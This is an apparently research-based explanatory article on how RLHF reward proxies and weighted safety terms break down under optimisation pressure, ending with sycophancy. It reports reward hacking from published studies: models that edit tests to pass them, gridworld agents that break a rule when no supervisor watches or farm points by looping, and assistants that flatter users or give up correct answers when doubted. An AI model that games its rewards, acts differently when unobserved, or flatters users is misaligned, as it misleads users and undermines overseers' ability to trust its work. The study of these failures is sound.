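# Sycophancy and proxy gaming: why weighted safety terms give way under optimisation pressure

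## Training a language model on several rewards at once

A weighted safety term is a safety score that developers add, with a finite weight, to the objective on which they train a language model. The same sum includes other scores, such as correctness, helpfulness, brevity and how much people liked the answer. A recurring worry is that the safety term will stop preventing unsafe behaviour once training optimises the total strongly enough, or once someone searches for cases where the term fails. This failure might explain sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Assessing the worry requires knowing where the scores come from and how training uses them.

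### From comparisons to a reward

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible response. Researchers call the model being trained the policy when they treat it as this probability distribution. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward. After a model has learned to predict ordinary text, developers adapt it to answering people, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps: training a model that can follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and then optimising the language model against the reward model.

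OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). It first fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on demonstrations of good answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine sampled responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The data are noisy, since the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

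The reward model turns these comparisons into a number for each response. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired choices. If responses i and j have scores r_i and r_j, the probability that a judge prefers i is

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the judge picks the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To fit the model, developers adjust it until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. For each pair this means minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The resulting score is an estimate of which response a labeller would pick. Whether the labeller was right to pick it does not enter the formula.

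In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a brake. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. The objective becomes

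maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the starting model and β the strength of the brake. KL divergence is the average, over responses that the new policy produces, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two models have identical distributions, and it grows when the new policy favours responses that were improbable before. In practice the penalty falls on each token (a word or piece of a word), while the reward model's score arrives only at the last one. The experiments in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used values of β between 0.01 and 0.05.

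*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to this objective as π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). A small difference in reward can therefore greatly change the odds between two responses. If one response scores half a point above another and β is 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in its favour by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to π_ref. Training moves the model towards this optimum, though a real run may not reach it.

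### Proxies, Goodhart's law and optimisation pressure

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of what they want. The British economist Charles Goodhart gave the classic warning about proxies in 1975. Writing about monetary policy, he said that a regularity seen in past data tends to break down once "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

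In RLHF, the regularity is the correlation between the reward model's score and the real quality of a response. Developers observe that correlation on the responses their labellers compared. Training then moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, including kinds that were rare or absent in the comparisons, where nobody has checked that the correlation holds. The result is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model earns more reward even on new prompts, but the reward doesn't fully match the goal.

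How far a policy games its reward depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection favours high-scoring responses. Two common ways to increase this pressure are reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) names as the typical methods of optimising a reward-model score. During reinforcement learning, the policy's KL divergence from the starting model rises steadily, so researchers use it to measure how far the policy has moved.

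Best-of-n does not train the model at all. The developer draws n responses from the starting model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest. Since this selection also produces a new distribution over responses, it too has a KL divergence from the starting model, which researchers usually calculate as

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

If all possible responses are ranked by reward, each has a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

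The formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64, and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The growth is logarithmic, so going from 64 samples to 1,000 adds less than three nats.

These figures are upper bounds on the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved this for the formula, which much of the literature had treated as exact, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. The counterexample from Beirami and colleagues is a model with only two possible outputs, each equally likely. Even if selection picks the better output every time, the KL divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula rises without limit as n grows. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that n draws hardly ever contain a repeat, which is roughly true of long free-text answers but not of answers to yes-or-no questions.

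KL divergence is a good guide to optimisation pressure within one method, but only a rough guide when comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that, per nat of KL divergence, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n both at improving the policy and at over-optimising it.

### When the reward is a sum

So far there has been one reward, but developers now often use several. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, describe a growing practice of training against multiple rewards that a program can check, such as whether a model's call to an outside tool is correct and whether it has the right format. The usual way to combine rewards, according to Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, is a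 sum with fixed weights:

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y).

OpenAI similarly says that the reward signals in its post-training come from various sources, and that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour.

When several rewards are summed, the training algorithm receives only the total, so under equal weights a correct answer in the wrong format earns the same reward as a wrong answer in the correct format. Yuan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had settled on short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards and are much easier to produce than right ones.

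The damage lasted to the end of training for one model. With fixed weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while its format score rose from 25.6% to 94.4%. With weights that adapted during training, the same model finished at 60.7% accuracy. A weaker starting model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% under the same fixed weights, so they do not always cause lasting damage. Each reward measured something the researchers wanted, and the trouble came from adding them up.

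### Three ways to put safety into an objective

Accuracy was one of three reward terms in that experiment, and safety is often one term among several too. Developers can instead set a limit on harm or rank safety ahead of every other goal. Here, R is the task reward and C is measured harm.

Suppose a courier has three possible plans for a shift. Let R be the number of parcels delivered and C the number of minutes of speeding recorded by the van's tracker.

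| Plan | Parcels (R) | Minutes speeding (C) | R − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Brisk | 46 | 4 | 38 |
| Reckless | 70 | 20 | 30 |

The weighted sum puts a fine on speeding:

maximise E[R − λC].

The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of measured harm. If the courier loses the pay for two parcels for each minute of speeding (λ = 2), the careful plan has the highest value. If the courier loses the pay for only one (λ = 1), the three plans are worth 40, 42 and 50, and the reckless plan has the highest value.

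A hard constraint sets a limit d on measured harm that no amount of other reward may buy off:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

A five-minute limit on speeding rules out the reckless plan, however many parcels it delivers. The courier picks the brisk plan, because speeding for less than five minutes carries no penalty.

Strict priority, also known as lexicographic order, puts the goals in sequence:

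find the lowest achievable E[C]; among the policies that reach it, maximise E[R].

The courier takes the careful plan. Parcels only break ties between plans with equally little speeding, so no number of them could justify one extra recorded second of speeding.

In published work the weighted sum often comes with an intention that safety should win. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains models that read both images and text and can ask a clarifying question before they answer. Its reward is

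R_total = w_s·R_safe + w_h·R_help − w_o·R_over + w_e·R_eff,

with terms for the safety of the final answer, the helpfulness of the dialogue, the refusal of harmless requests, and efficiency, meaning fewer clarifying questions. The designers wanted the safety term to dominate and kept the efficiency weight small, because an efficiency term carried over from earlier systems had discouraged clarifying questions in just the cases where they mattered for safety. In form, though, this is still a fine on harm and not a limit.

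### The argument as premises

The worry about weighted safety terms can now take the form of an argument.

1. A weighted safety term sets a finite price on harm.
2. Proxies stand in for both task reward and harm.
3. Stronger optimisation finds responses for which paying the price is worthwhile, or on which the measure is wrong.
4. In an adversarial regime, such responses are the ones that get selected.

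Therefore the safety term gives way.

Under R − λC, a response with one more unit of measured harm scores higher whenever it brings more than λ in extra reward. Suppose the courier in the example finds a motorway loop that allows 100 deliveries but requires 20 minutes of speeding. With λ = 2, this route scores 100 − 2 × 20 = 60, while the careful plan, previously the best, still scores 40. The penalty for speeding is unchanged, but by searching further the courier has found a route whose extra deliveries outweigh it.

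InstructGPT and *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* both measure safety with proxies for harm, though these may be good ones. For InstructGPT, OpenAI first asked its labellers whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower criteria, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected class. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* uses another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to decide whether an answer counts as safe.

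A measurement error can defeat a safety term whatever its weight. If the tracker loses its signal in a long tunnel, a reckless 70-parcel route through the tunnel may be recorded as zero minutes of speeding. The weighted sum then ranks that route first, above even the motorway loop. The five-minute limit and strict priority also rank it first, because all three methods use the recorded figure. A safety term can therefore fail in two ways. It can be outweighed, which requires a finite weight, or it can be gamed, which requires only a flaw in the measurement and a search thorough enough to find it.

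The remaining premise is about selection. An adversarial regime is a setting in which cases come up because the safeguard fails on them, whether the training process, the model or a person selects them. A courier on ordinary rounds might go years without driving through the tunnel, but a dispatcher who wants fast deliveries and has noticed what the tracker does underground will assign the tunnel route every day.

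## How true quality falls as a proxy is optimised harder

A reward model is slightly wrong about a great many responses, and nobody knows in advance which of its errors training will amplify. Researchers therefore study how the average quality of a policy's responses changes as optimisation pressure rises.

Each response has a proxy score U and a true quality V. Over-optimisation begins when the average of U keeps rising but the average of V stops. An over-optimised policy may still be far better than the model it started from, but its average V has passed its peak.

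*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, and the goal is general performance.

Misspecifying a reward is different from over-optimising it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank responses in the order that the true objective would. By this definition, nearly every reward is misspecified before training begins, including the ones that work well. If a developer rewards word count alone, quality may fall from the first step. Over-optimisation is harder to deal with because the same reward can be useful for a while and then become harmful.

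Over-optimisation does not require deliberate cheating. A policy can learn to pad its answers because padded answers scored well, without representing the reward model as something to fool. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" for the whole range of behaviour, from wordiness to rewriting the tests meant to check a model's code.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

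Regressional Goodhart is selection for noise. Suppose that a reward model's score is true quality plus a random error, because some labellers misread some answers. The top-scoring responses will tend to be good, but they will also tend to be lucky. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, a response that scores s points above average has an expected quality of

s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

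above average. With a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for the error, a response that scores 5 points above average is, on average, only 4 points better. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since expected quality still goes up whenever the score does. When experiments show quality going down, something else must be happening.

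In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches cases unlike those in which people saw the proxy correlate with true quality. An instrument that measures wind speed correctly up to its design limit may read too low in a hurricane. Similarly, if longer answers were almost always better among those that labellers compared, the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy then produces answers far longer than any in the data, and the rule no longer holds for them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

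Causal Goodhart occurs when someone pursues a goal by changing a quantity that correlates with it but doesn't cause it. Informative answers tend to be long, so length correlates with quality, but the information makes them good. Padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. This can happen at ordinary lengths, without extrapolation.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent whose goals differ from those of whoever chose the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the (possibly apocryphal) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. A similar case with language models is a coding model that is rewarded for passing tests and edits the tests.

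### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing V, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point of dozens of training runs. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked the gold score throughout.

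The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Two simple curves fit the results. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold score set to zero, they are

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, and

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

The coefficient α governs the early gains and β the later losses. (This β is separate from the strength of the KL penalty, which is written with the same letter.) The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. With the illustrative values α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the peak is at log d = 2, or d = e² ≈ 7.4, which corresponds to a KL divergence (d²) of about 55 nats. The gold score there is βd, or about 1.5. The score then declines, and at roughly 400 nats the policy is no better than the starting model.

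Because α/β sits in an exponent, small changes in β move the peak a long way:

| β (with α = 0.6) | KL divergence at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 403 nats | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 55 nats | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | 7 nats | 0.8 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With the same illustrative coefficients, the peak would be at only 2.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 25 samples. However, the fitted coefficients differ between the two methods.

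Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying various forms and keeping the ones that fitted, rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning curve cannot be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. However, the researchers settled on the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

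Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so policies could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell, while α in the reinforcement-learning curve hardly changed. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons were barely better than chance. Four times as much data gave a clear improvement, whereas going over the same data four times added nothing. A policy of 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

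Gao and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart, and β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy's responses drift away from those the proxy was trained on. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart effects from models this weak, and they warn that the curves may break down once models can manipulate the proxy on purpose.

If β reflects drift away from the training data, collecting fresh labels during optimisation should help. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model at each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score gains βd log k. In the example above, four stages instead of one would add about 2 points at d = 7.4, more than doubling the gold score. Gao and colleagues calculated this from the formula but did not test it. The formula must fail at some point, because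 otherwise the gains would grow without limit as k increased.

Adding a KL penalty, the usual way to limit how far training moves a policy, did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. The penalty also made the policy settle at a lower divergence, so its effect on quality was equivalent to stopping training early. That can still help if the policy would otherwise pass the peak in gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

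A larger limitation is that the gold model's scores define true quality in these experiments, so the experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from its labeller. If human labellers prefer answers that merely look right, optimising for their approval can go wrong even if the reward model predicts that approval perfectly. Sycophancy is largely an example of this gap between approval and true quality, which the gold-model experiments don't measure.

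### The same curve without a separate reward model

One might hope to escape by getting rid of the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by working backwards from the exact solution to the training objective, π* ∝ π_ref · e^(r/β), where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

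The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can therefore put the first term directly into the formula and adjust the policy, which also serves as the reward model, until it fits people's choices.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

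The reinforcement-learning curve from the gold-model experiments also fits these win rates. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well as the curve did. The evidence is therefore stronger for the rise and fall in win rate than for the curve's logarithmic term.

Model size mattered here, unlike in OpenAI's experiment. The 1-billion-parameter model began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. The two findings are probably consistent, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models held up better in the gold-model experiments.

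Developers can't easily spot the turning point from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between how accurately a model's implicit reward picked the preferred summary and how good its own summaries were. GPT-4 judged the summaries, and its verdict is also a proxy, so the decline in win rates may not match what readers would say.

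### Why the size of rare errors matters

The experiments show a decline but don't establish when it must occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) addresses this question through the distribution of the proxy's errors. Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, while normal distributions are light-tailed.

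If errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous average reward while staying close to the starting model. Suppose the policy makes all responses whose error exceeds some large threshold t more likely, so that their combined probability is 10/t. Because each error is at least t, these responses add about 10 points or more to the average reward. The table gives the KL divergence this requires for two error distributions.

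| Probability that the error exceeds t | Cost with t = 100 | Cost with t = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| t⁻³ (heavy tail) | 1.1 nats | 0.02 nats |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.7 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the penalty for exploiting them falls towards zero as they become more extreme. At a penalty strength of 0.05, a divergence of 0.02 nats would subtract 0.001 points, against a gain of at least 10. Average quality barely changes, because 99.9% of the policy's responses still come from the original distribution. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the reward grows without limit but the user gets no benefit. With a light tail, this strategy fails because the responses needed are so improbable that making them common incurs a large penalty.

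This proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. In the table's case with the lowest KL divergence, the starting model produces the required responses once in a trillion draws, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples may never generate one. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which would allow quality to improve. A developer can also rule the problem out by capping the reward, but the reward then no longer reflects real differences above the cap.

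They also prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty towards zero makes the average quality of the optimal policy grow without limit. Strong optimisation of an imperfect proxy is desirable under these conditions.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies to real reward models by examining two open ones. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts generated by a Llama model looked roughly normal, as did the scores a smaller model gave to random strings of tokens. They then ran an automated search for high-scoring strings. Using the best one for 1% of responses would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. Tails this light leave little scope for catastrophic Goodhart, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible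 strings.

Reward models with light-tailed scores ought to be safe to optimise, yet over-optimisation is easy to produce. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy equals quality except for middling responses (within one standard deviation of the average), where it has a normally distributed error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but almost every response with an extreme score is a middling one with a large error, and no amount of selection raises expected quality more than one standard deviation above the average. Kwa and colleagues state the limit as zero, but it is one, because the best middling responses need the smallest error to reach an extreme score. Their example still shows that optimising a proxy can soon stop improving quality even when the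 proxy is unbiased and light-tailed.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which optimising the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law benign when goal and discrepancy are jointly normal and the goal varies more, because selecting for ever higher values of the measure then keeps raising the goal, even though the correlation between measure and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. A vanishing correlation alone is therefore not enough to diagnose over-optimisation.

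When the proxy score and true quality are jointly normal, expected quality is a linear function of the score, so a proxy that starts out useful stays useful. This suggests that quality can rise and then fall only if its relation to the score changes as the score increases, as it does in extremal Goodhart.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selecting for high scores drives the goal to its minimum. The discrepancy is heavy-tailed, and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is smallest. The expected goal falls in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the score threshold and b measures how light the discrepancy's tail is. Doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when b = 3 and to an eighth when b = 4, so a lighter tail makes matters worse in this example. The effect of selection therefore depends on which responses have large proxy errors, as well as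 on how large those errors can get.

### Observed and hidden reward in gridworlds

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) looks for the same divergence in models that act over several steps. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017, so that language models can play them as text. Some puzzles have both an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which records whether the agent behaved as the designers intended.

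In a puzzle called Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a tile where the agent loses points only when a supervisor is watching. The hidden reward includes the penalty either way. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect points by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, all of them scored near the bottom on both observed and hidden reward. In Absent Supervisor, training sharply raised the observed reward of the two smaller models, but their hidden reward stayed near zero. The larger models improved on hidden reward too. Two of the three 7-billion-parameter runs reached about 10 hidden points and 25 observed points. The 14-billion-parameter run reached about 25 hidden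 and 40 observed, although the researchers stopped it before it had fully converged. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models ended with about 22 observed points and roughly zero hidden points, out of a possible 50 or so.

In these results, true performance stalls more than it falls. The results also mix two problems. In Absent Supervisor, an agent that breaks the rule unobserved earns more, so the observed reward favours the wrong behaviour. In Boat Race, completing laps would have earned about twice as much observed reward as oscillating did. The models had therefore not found the best policy even for the proxy, and a more thorough search might have produced the intended behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploration failure, in which a competent model finds a decent strategy at once and never tries the better one.

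Assigning credit to individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their own history and rewarding more varied outputs all failed to fix the problem. Part of the failure came from the prompts, which never stated the goal. In a separate test without training, adding an instruction to complete laps raised Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward in Boat Race from −9 to 22. But a reasoning version of the same model scored 48 without that instruction. And in Distributional Shift, a puzzle with no gap between observed and hidden reward, ordinary training worked well at every size.

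### When optimising a proxy does no harm

Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking as an inevitable result of reducing complex human aims to a simple score and then optimising it. The positive results on light-tailed, independent errors are evidence against this being inevitable. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines the question using a model without random errors that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020.

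In this model, the state of the world has several valuable features, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so at some point having more of one feature means having less of another. The proxy includes only some of the features. If optimisation converges on the state with the highest proxy score, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, reducing an omitted feature further would free resources to increase an included one and raise the score.

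Optimising a proxy that omits part of the true value can lower or raise that value, depending on the starting state. Suppose that true value is x + y, that the proxy counts only x, and that the feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 with neither feature below zero. Optimising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the starting state is (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If it is (2, 2), true value rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because y can fall by only 2 before it reaches zero, while x rises by about 2.25.

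Even the second person may overshoot. If the optimiser uses up the spare resources first, it reaches (4, 2), with a value of 6. It then sacrifices y for tiny gains in x, and value falls to 4.25. This is over-optimisation in the exact sense, although the outcome is still better than doing nothing.

In another of Neth's examples, true value does not fall. Let true value be x + 2y, let the proxy count only y, and let the budget be x + y ≤ 5. Moving a unit from x to y loses one point of value and gains two. Giving up x is therefore the right decision, and the state with the highest proxy score is also the best state, even though the proxy ignores the value of x.

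Neth derives two conditions from such cases. Minimal Balance requires every best feasible state to keep at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so optimising the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is stronger, requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now and that any feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If it holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were. Neth prefers these conditions to the one in the 2020 paper, which ignores the features' actual lower limits and rules out any measure of value that has a worst possible level.

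Where Actual Balance fails, optimisation may be harmless or even beneficial. It may also be harmless where the optimiser has too little control to reduce the omitted features enough to matter, or where someone stops it in time, since the results concern only the long run and do not show how soon the damage comes. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible in most cases people care about, because few would call the present state of education or health so bad that everything unmeasured could fall to its minimum without loss.

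For a language model whose reward includes a safety term, the omitted features are the harms that the term does not measure. If avoiding one of these harms reduces any rewarded quality, a fully optimised policy will no longer avoid it. The policy will then be worse than the starting model if that harm at its worst outweighs everything gained elsewhere. The theorem does not imply that measured harm will reach its worst level, because the proxy includes it.

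## Sycophancy as the result of optimising for approval

If raters prefer agreement to correction, a language model will learn to flatter even when the reward model predicts their choices perfectly. Larger reward models and more comparisons helped in the gold-model experiments, but neither corrects a bias in the raters' own preferences.

### What counts as sycophancy

A reply is sycophantic only if it sacrifices accuracy or sound judgement to please the user. A gentle correction isn't sycophantic, because the user still learns of the mistake. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic either.

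Ignorance is harder to rule out. Suppose a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and the model agrees. It may be deferring to the user, or it may have learned the same mistake from its training text. Asking the question again without the user's opinion usually shows which, since a model that answers correctly on its own but changes its answer to match a hint is deferring. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes this comparison between a neutral prompt and a biased one as the common template for sycophancy tests.

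A model is justified in changing its answer if the user gives a reason, such as a counterexample or a better source. "Are you sure?" gives almost no reason, so a model that abandons a correct answer in response is sycophantic. If it abandons a wrong answer under the same pressure, accuracy improves and the definition doesn't cover the reply, although the same habit may be behind both replies.

In their mathematics, Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy. Let A(x, y) be 1 if response y endorses the stance in prompt x, and 0 if y corrects that stance. The sycophancy of a policy is the average of A over prompts in which the user's stance is false. They intend this definition to exclude mistakes the model would make anyway, but A is also 1 when the model endorses a false stance because it shares the user's misconception. The measure is therefore most informative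 for comparisons, such as between the same model before and after training.

Much of what people ask chatbots has no reference answer to check the reply against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term social sycophancy for excessive affirmation of users themselves, including their actions, perspectives and self-image. In one example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong", and the model replies that the user did what was right for them. The reply contradicts the user's stated belief, so a test for agreement with explicit claims would count it as a correction. Under the broader definition, it is sycophantic if the user did behave badly and was hoping for reassurance, but it is good advice if the guilt was misplaced. Applying the definition here therefore requires already knowing whether the conduct was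 wrong.

A second hard case comes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are to blame in a dispute. Someone had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on the branch of a tree. The forum judged that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate. That answer alone doesn't show whether the model was flattering the person or takes a lenient view of litter. One test would be to have the park keeper describe the same event and ask for a verdict on the visitor. A lenient model would defend the visitor to the keeper too, while a sycophantic one would side with whoever was asking.

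### What raters preferred

Perez and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic were the first to document the behaviour systematically, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They found that larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's preferred answer, and that RLHF could strengthen the tendency. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei and colleagues (2023) found that sycophancy on questions of opinion also rose with model size in Google's PaLM models. It rose with instruction tuning too, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good answers. Instruction tuning needs no comparisons between responses, so raters' preferences are probably not the only source of sycophancy.

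*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The assistants rated a text more favourably if the user claimed to have written it, gave up correct answers when the user expressed doubt, leaned towards answers the user had hinted at, and repeated the user's mistakes.

The same researchers examined the human comparisons that Anthropic used for training. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even when the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and the reward models trained on their judgements sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a truthful one. These results showed that the training data contained an incentive to agree, but not how much of an assistant's sycophancy came from that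 incentive or whether more optimisation would always make it worse.

### When optimisation makes agreement more common

Shapira and colleagues answer the second of these questions with a short calculation. Let g(x, y) measure some behaviour, for instance with g = 1 if a response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal policy reweights the starting model's responses by e^(βr). Here β is the optimisation pressure, which is the reciprocal of the KL-penalty strength that earlier formulas called β, so a penalty strength of 0.05 is a pressure of 20.

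The average of g under the new policy is E[g · e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)], where both averages run over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old average, E[g], gives Theorem 1:

change in average g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

Because the denominator is always positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(βr) among the starting model's responses. Optimisation therefore makes sycophancy more common on some prompts and rarer on others, depending on which responses the reward model scores highly.

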